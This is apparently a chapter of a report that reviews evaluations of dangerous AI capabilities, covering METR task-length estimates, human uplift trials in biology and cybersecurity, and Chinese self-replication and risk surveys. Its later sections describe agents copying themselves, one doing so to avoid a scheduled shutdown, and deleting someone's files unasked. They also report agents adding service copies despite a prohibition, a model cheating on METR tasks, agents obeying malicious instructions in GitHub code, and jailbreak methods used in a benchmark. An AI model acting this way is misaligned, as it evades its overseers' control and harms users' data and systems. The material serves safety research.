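A correlation between benchmark scores across weak and strong models is much less useful for comparing two strong ones. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Models with similar scores on some tests can differ more widely on others. GPT-5.5, for example, was close to Claude Mythos Preview on several older hacking tests but far behind it on ExploitBench. General benchmarks are therefore useful for tracking the whole field, but a middling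 score is poor evidence that a particular model lacks a particular dangerous skill.

### From short tasks to long ones

The inference is even weaker from short tasks to long ones. In SWE-bench Verified, 196 of the 500 tasks would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Each task has a written description and a definite right answer. An AI system running its own research programme would have to work for weeks and decide for itself what was worth doing.

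Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error makes the whole task fail. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. With 95% reliability per step, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 99% reliability, it is 82%. A four-point improvement on single steps, which would look minor on a benchmark, more than doubles the success rate on the 20-step task. Even at 99%, the chance of completing 200 steps is 13%.

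Real agents can correct some of their errors. If an agent gets a step right with probability *p* and notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its effective reliability per step is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that is right on 95% of steps and repairs four out of five errors is effectively 99% reliable, so its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%, although it makes as many mistakes as before. In one example from PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 began a training run that hit a time limit after almost six hours. It cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, trained again, and later tracked down a missing file. The model it was training went from 0% to 37.3% on a coding test within the task's ten hours.

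Recovery only helps when a mistake is reversible. A failed training run wastes time, but an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access for good. Tests without defenders can therefore exaggerate how well an agent would do when people are watching for it. Single-attempt success rates can instead understate what an agent could achieve by retrying, as they did for the Illinois hacking agent. An agent with a 36% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 74% of the time.

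### METR's measure of task length

METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, tries to measure directly how performance changes with the length of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to how long people take, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

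METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it lacks reliable times, as for 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate or a similar substitute. For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

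log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects the model's ability and β reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. From 2019 to 2025, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person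 about a working week and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent, since seven months of growth at that rate would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 46.

METR's data also show that the arithmetic above oversimplifies by treating errors as independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Many of the failures must come from something specific that the model can't do, because if they were mostly random slips, results would vary from run to run on nearly every task. Repeated attempts will help less with those failures than the 74% figure suggests.

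The individual estimates are much less certain than they look on the chart. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few tasks hard enough for it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR later warned that any estimate above 16 hours from this suite was unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated (METR, 2026).

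In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore solid enough for forecasting, but a company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs the horizon itself, which is less certain.

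Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal steps on METR's scale mean equal progress. The two statisticians, at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted success in results from 26 models. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but the relation between difficulty and human time may not hold for tasks longer than those tested. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader argument that no current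 measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for judging autonomy, because METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check, and it is easy to train models on such work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's November update added open-ended tasks, on which the models' results were less impressive. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

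Results from real workplaces support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, projected METR horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam derived the projections from scores on Epoch AI's general index, so part of the difference may come from that conversion. Still, the gap is large enough to doubt that an agent with a week-long horizon can reliably do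 a week of research.

An agent that cannot do research alone may still speed it up when people choose the questions and check the answers, and tests of unsupervised work do not measure that effect. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study according to which AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

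## Trials that compare people with and without AI, and agents with professionals

A benchmark measures what a model does alone, but many threats studied in this field involve a person using a model. That person may ask poor questions, believe wrong answers or lack the manual skill to follow correct instructions. They might also have found everything they needed with a search engine. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources alone. To measure it, researchers have to observe people attempting the task with and without the model.

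### What the design adds

In the simplest design, one group gets AI models and the internet, and a control group gets only the internet. Researchers need the control group to measure how many people would succeed without AI. They assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill, patience and anything else about the participants that affects the result. If participants chose for themselves, the AI group might attract people who were already better with computers. In blinded scoring, the judges don't know which group produced the work, so their expectations about AI can't influence the marks. The participants can't be blinded, because they know whether they have a chatbot.

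In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used a model and another used a search engine. A third used a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. This third group let the researchers measure help with starting a plan separately from help with improving one.

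Blinded experts sometimes rated the AI-assisted instructions as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a meaningful improvement over the search engine only for radiological weapons. Without a control group, they would not have seen how little AI seemed to add.

### How to read an uplift figure

Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 15% succeed with it (these numbers are invented). There are three common ways to describe the change:

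- The difference is 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points.
- The ratio of success rates is 15 / 10 = 1.5.
- The odds ratio compares successes per failure: (15 / 85) / (10 / 90) = 1.59.

A rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.5% is a ratio of 1.5 but a difference of only half a percentage point, so a ratio means little without the starting rate. When AI raises the success rate, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of success rates.

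With 20 people in each group, success rates of 10% and 15% mean that two people succeeded in one group and three in the other. The margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 20 points, so the result is consistent with a large benefit, no effect or some harm. A trial would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15%.

Some company trials are far smaller. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared novices using its model Beam with novices using another model, Kimi K3, on planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant. The study also had no internet-only group, so it could show at most whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi.

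### Novices at a computer

In February 2026, SecureBio and the data company Scale AI published a much more informative trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. It tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten of the novices, mostly with arts or social-science backgrounds, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and knew Python, typically did one long coding or design task each, and the researchers chose at random who could use AI.

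The AI group could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which was added partway through. The control group could search the internet but had to avoid AI features such as Google's automatic summaries. Most written questions had a time limit of 1.5 hours, and the longest task allowed 13 hours.

| Test | Time limit per task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
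| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Fragment Design, from ABC-Bench | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Across all the tests, adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper's abstract says that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

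The AI group scored higher on all of the eight sets except Long-Form Virology. The researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the method, which removed much of the searching that a model might have helped with. Neither group scored any points on ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 22.2%, but 25.3% on a molecular biology test, where experts scored 32.5%. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the results don't show that a novice with a chatbot would beat a virologist given the same time.

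Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone reached 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. Many novices were evidently poor at recognising or using a good answer, so a model's score alone can overstate how well a novice would do with its help.

The paper's evidence about safeguards is weaker than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting hazardous information despite the safeguards. That figure is the share of cases in which an AI system read participants' written comments and found no sign of such difficulty, so it may include people who met refusals but didn't mention them. The same method detected refusals in the comments of 22.1% of the control group, who had no models to refuse them, so the labels are unreliable. When the researchers ran four models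 on Long-Form Virology without human participants, two refused most or all of the prompts. Safeguards did sometimes work, but participants with access to several models could switch to one that answered.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety filters turned off.

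Participants had safety training but no instruction in the techniques. They received a goal for each task and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. To keep the work safe, Active Site used harmless bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease. Two coordinators collected the coded samples and mixed the groups' work together, so the staff who scored it did not know who had used AI.

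The main measure, which Active Site registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
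| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. The interval for that result runs from a fall of three-quarters to more than a doubling, so the trial did not rule out an effect in either direction. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rate was much lower, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

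Some results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site tracked. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered measure. Still, it makes a very large average effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

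The result surprised many specialists. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate prediction records) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that participants' forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw the result and one another's estimates. Participants also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, so they don't expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift.

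### Why the two results differ

The two trials used many of the same models, yet AI greatly improved novices' scores on computer-based tasks and had no clear effect on completing the laboratory work. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. One difference is that participants at a computer can submit what the model wrote, whereas those in a laboratory still have to carry out the instructions and keep the cells alive. In the computer-based trial, about 80% of participants with AI asked it for direct answers to key questions.

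Active Site's participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows technique better than text.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that besides struggling with manual work, many people in the AI group had trouble choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested extra pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the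 right method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 60 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

The higher figure could be misleading, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But the reanalysis weakens the argument that the trial proved that hands-on skill is a lasting barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the earlier models' mistakes and handled badly written prompts better. They expect later trials to find more uplift, which is plausible, but better advice on one step doesn't show how many more novices would finish the whole sequence.

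### AI agents against professional hackers

Cybersecurity researchers can instead compare an agent with the people whose work it might do. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), a study led from Stanford University, compared ten of these professionals with six existing agents and a new scaffold called ARTEMIS. All of them looked for flaws in a large research university's computer science networks, which included about 8,000 machines that people were using.

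ARTEMIS has a supervising model that divides the work among sub-agents, which can investigate several machines at once. Another component checks findings before submitting them. The researchers tested one version built entirely on GPT-5 and another that used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They asked the professionals for at least ten hours of work and counted only what ARTEMIS found in its first ten hours.

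Each finding's score was the sum of its technical complexity and a severity weight from 1 to 8. A flaw that the tester confirmed but did not exploit scored lower.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-ranked professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
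| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| Cybench's agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| Cybench's agent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version outscored five. The other three agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task. The exact ranking could easily change, because each agent configuration ran once and only 5.2 points separate second place from third, less than the severity weight of one critical flaw. The top professional had also studied the network before the official start.

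Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings, while five of the 11 findings from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were false. It once reported logging in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But both versions broke into an old server that every professional missed, because modern browsers would not load the server's page and ARTEMIS could connect from the command line.

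The version of ARTEMIS that placed second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional's average salary. The abstract reports the second place alongside a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the lower cost is for a different version, which used GPT-5 and cost $18.21 an hour. Neither version's cost includes the researcher who watched the agent throughout and could stop it.

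This study also shows that a benchmark can miss a large difference between agents. GPT-5 solved about as many of Cybench's tasks with ARTEMIS (48.6%) as with Cybench's own agent (45.9%). On the university network, it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with Cybench's agent. A scaffold that can plan and keep track of many targets is apparently much more useful on a large network than on a short puzzle.

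The test was still easier than a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues also did not test professionals working with AI, so the study compares agents with people and does not measure uplift.

### Cost, speed and ethical limits

Trials with people are slow. The Active Site laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to an article by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models appeared while it was under way. Benchmarks can cost as much to develop, but they are much quicker to rerun. The article puts the cost of developing LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million.

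METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks to assess the models released in between. Each trial would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. This is sensible for models that a company can restrict after release, but it doesn't work for open-weight models, which a company can't withdraw if a later trial finds a serious problem.

Ethical limits also weaken the inference, because no responsible researcher will ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so even a laboratory trial uses a substitute. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything and carry out the whole process. An attacker could also take longer than eight weeks or get help from other people.

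Most of these trials study novices, who are easier to recruit than experts and can work on tasks with known answers. Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement for a well-equipped group with specialists could matter more than a larger relative uplift for novices. To test that, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts for work that nobody has done before and find a way to score it without helping to create a new weapon.

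## Risk evaluation by Chinese universities and institutes

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two freely available models could make working copies of themselves, an autonomy risk that general agent benchmarks don't test directly. Chinese groups have since run some of the field's broadest surveys, often covering around 20 models and many kinds of risk.

### Who does the work

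| Body | Status | Main work on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Public university in Shanghai | Self-replication experiments |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research institute backed by the Shanghai government | A risk framework, two technical reports and the DeepSight toolkit |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research institute backed by the Beijing government | ForesightSafety Bench |
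| Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research academy | ForesightSafety Bench, with the Beijing institute |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise, by its own description | Frameworks written with the Shanghai laboratory and with Z.AI |
| Z.AI | Company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing | A framework for open-weight models, and the GLM models themselves |

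These bodies overlap. Zeng Yi, a senior author of ForesightSafety Bench, lists five affiliations on that paper, including the Beijing institute and the state academy. Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops the InternLM models, which are not among the models in its two technical reports.

The state is closely involved in the wider field. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Concordia hosted a safety forum. The contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) include two Tsinghua professors, state telecoms companies and private developers such as Tencent. Zeng led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the report states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country.

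Public funding and official attention are not evidence that officials choose the experiments or conclusions, and some results are unflattering to Chinese companies. Fudan's first study found the highest copying rate in a model from Alibaba, and the Beijing institute ranked Anthropic's Claude models as the safest it tested.

### Fudan's self-replication experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the Fudan group tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The experiment needed open-weight models because an agent built on one of OpenAI's models relies on OpenAI's servers, so a copy of that agent would stop working if the company switched off the model.

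The scaffold let the model run terminal commands, read messages from background programs and declare the task finished. At each step the model had to explain the situation, say what was missing, note what it had learned, plan three steps ahead and choose an action. The researchers told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then did not intervene. An attempt succeeded if it produced a second system that ran independently of the first and could do everything the first could.

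Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. Neither model refused. In three trials, Llama failed to find a way to do it, and sometimes started a dummy server instead of a real copy of the model. In another failed run, the agent identified a possible port conflict between two programs and shut down the server running its own model. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of each model's true success rate. Qwen's could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, and Llama's from about 19% to 81%.

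The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models on a harder version of the task. The agent had to log in to a service that allocated a separate container, transfer its code and the model's weights, install missing software, and start both the model and the agent program. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B each succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. The correlation between a model's success rate and its average score on a benchmark of general ability was 0.69.

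In some runs, the researchers also introduced problems on the target machine, such as too little disk space. The agent responded by deleting existing files without being told to, which on a real machine would have meant deleting someone's data.

### What copying on instruction shows

Pan and colleagues contrast their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose tests had found that models could complete few of the steps needed for self-replication. They suggest that the companies had not brought out their models' full abilities. This is possible, but the tasks also differed. OpenAI's version involved a Bitcoin wallet, and Google's used its commercial cloud platform. The Fudan team put the login details in the prompt and provided a machine with a suitable processor. Fudan's experiments therefore show that some models can do the technical work of copying themselves once they have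 access to a computer, but not that a model could obtain the money, hardware or passwords.

Another dispute concerns Fudan's use of an instruction telling agents to copy themselves. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory argue that a high success rate on request does not amount to a high risk, because it doesn't measure whether an agent would copy itself unasked. Fudan's result is still useful as a measure of capability, since a person could give the instruction, but it is not evidence of propensity.

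Fudan reported one case in which an agent copied itself without being explicitly told to. The agent read in a file that an upgrade would permanently shut down its current version. Its instructions were to try to keep the system operating and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another server. Copying was arguably a reasonable way to follow those instructions, so the case is weak evidence of a drive to survive.

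The Shanghai researchers gave 21 models ordinary maintenance jobs on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run many copies of a service. In one job, the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose, and could do so by adding copies of its own service. The researchers recorded the overuse rate, the share of ten trials in which the agent made more copies than the job needed. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in every trial, but Qwen's overuse rate was 100% and Claude's was 0%.

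In a second task, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. Adding copies in the same place would not help because the process would remove them too, so the agent had to set up a separate deployment, which the researchers describe as an escape. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports the results.

| Model | Overuse when demand rises | Overuse under threat of shutdown | Set up a separate deployment |
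|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |

The models that looked safest in the first job were among the worst in the second, and Qwen2.5 72B went from the highest possible overuse rate to zero. Overuse therefore seems to depend heavily on the job, which a single score for each model would hide. The last column is even harder to interpret as a measure of risk, because setting up a separate deployment was the correct way to do the job.

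The overuse rate can also fail to reflect disobedience. When the researchers repeated the first job but forbade agents to use more of the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, but its overuse rate stayed at zero because it never made more than the job required.

"Self-replication" is also a loose description of what these tests measure. Adding copies of a service is routine system administration, and Kubernetes does the copying. Several of the models are proprietary, so their weights were not on the cluster and could not be copied, and the new instances would not have met Fudan's requirement of independence. The experiments are better evidence about whether agents use resources carelessly than about whether they could escape human control.

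### The Shanghai framework and its verdicts

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It analyses each threat in three parts: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat (such as a criminal user or the model itself), and the ability that would make the harm possible. A red line marks an outcome that the authors consider intolerable, and a yellow line is an early warning. Together they define three zones:

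- **Green:** developers can release the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** developers need stronger protections and should control who can use the model.
- **Red:** developers should suspend development or release until they have reduced the risk.

The laboratory then applied the zones to 18 models in the first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and none reached the red zone. Thirteen of the models were open-weight, from Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, and five were proprietary, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

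| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone given |

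The 18 models included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Seven months earlier, Fudan had announced that both had crossed the self-replication red line. The two groups defined "red line" differently. Fudan counted a model as crossing it if the model made a working copy of itself on request, while the Shanghai laboratory reserved red for outcomes severe enough to justify stopping a release. A headline about a "red line" is therefore uninformative without the name of the group and its definition.

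Some of the green verdicts are weaker than they look. The only experiment listed under uncontrolled AI research tested whether models pretend to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. Such deception is a serious concern, but a model could pass the test and still be very good at AI research. The survey also left out some of the strongest models available by its cut-off date of 10 July 2025, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The biological and chemical verdict rests on tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, which, like WMDP, can't show whether anyone could do the laboratory work. The laboratory appropriately cautioned that firmer claims would need detailed analysis of specific threats.

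### What changed in the 2026 update

Version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It added 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, and tested ways to reduce the risks. However, the new self-replication experiment still used the 2025 models. The summary table no longer gives zones, so readers can't easily tell whether newer models have moved from green to yellow.

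The laboratory tested cyber offence with an expanded version of PACEbench, which has 32 simulated environments. Seventeen contain a single flaw, seven have several machines, five require a series of break-ins, and three have a firewall. Agents had five attempts at each environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest weighted score, 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. No model completed the longest chain of attacks.

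The report is inconsistent about the firewalls. Its text states that no model got past one, but its results table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 as each completing one of the three firewall tasks. The overall scores count these completions, and without them Claude's would be about 0.27. The laboratory concluded that the threat from advanced autonomous attacks remained low. That judgement was soon out of date, since by May Claude Mythos Preview was building working browser exploits.

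The update also examined agents that save their experiences and tools for later use, again under the heading of uncontrolled AI research. In one experiment, agents searching GitHub for code came across projects containing malicious instructions. They went ahead in 82% to 95% of the 371 cases, according to an AI judge. The researchers then added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe.

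| Model | Unsafe cases before the reminder | Unsafe cases after the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-max | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 89.0% | 89.2% |

The report describes such reminders as only superficial protection. That is fair for Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS, but the reminder removed nearly all of the measured problem for Gemini and Claude. It worked less well when agents reused unsafe tools they had made themselves, where Claude's rate stayed at 40%.

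Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have since produced version 2.0 of the underlying framework. It sets red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

### Two broader surveys

Two larger collections of tests also appeared in February 2026. The Shanghai laboratory released *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an open-source toolkit that compares 14 models on nine dimensions of frontier risk. It has two parts, DeepSafe and DeepScan. DeepSafe runs more than 20 existing safety benchmarks. DeepScan examines a model's internal activations to look for the causes of its behaviour, for example by measuring how clearly the model separates safe requests from harmful ones. This requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders could not use DeepScan on Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models.

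*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) divides AI safety into 20 areas and 94 narrower dimensions, ranging from hate speech and privacy to robots, scientific research and loss of control. The team, led from the Beijing institute, tested 22 models and ranked 18 of them overall. It also used five methods of getting around safeguards. The Claude models did best, followed by the DeepSeek and GPT series. Llama models seemed robust when asked directly but gave many more harmful responses when these methods were used.

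ForesightSafety Bench covers far more subjects than DeepSight, and Tong and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including the Shanghai laboratory's, for concentrating on known hazards. But ForesightSafety Bench's scores mainly describe how a model behaves, not what it can do. It also combines hate speech and self-replication in one ranking, which produces a number that is hard to use for any particular decision. DeepSight covers fewer dimensions and cautions against such a ranking because no model did best on all of them. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, came last on manipulation, although DeepSight's developers count it among the top models.

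The surveys report conflicting results on whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are safer. In DeepSight, reasoning helped models recognise harmful requests split between an image and text. In the Kubernetes experiments, Qwen3 models overused resources less when they reasoned first, though the difference (80% against 100% over ten trials) could be chance. In ForesightSafety Bench, however, a version of DeepSeek tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the standard one. Tong and colleagues interpret this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety, but a single pair of models can't establish a general rule.

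### A framework for open-weight releases

Chinese evaluators rely heavily on open-weight models, partly because some experiments require the weights and partly because companies and governments restrict access to American models. Chinese developers also release many of the strongest open-weight models, so deciding when to publish a model's weights is unusually urgent for them. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI addressed this question in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

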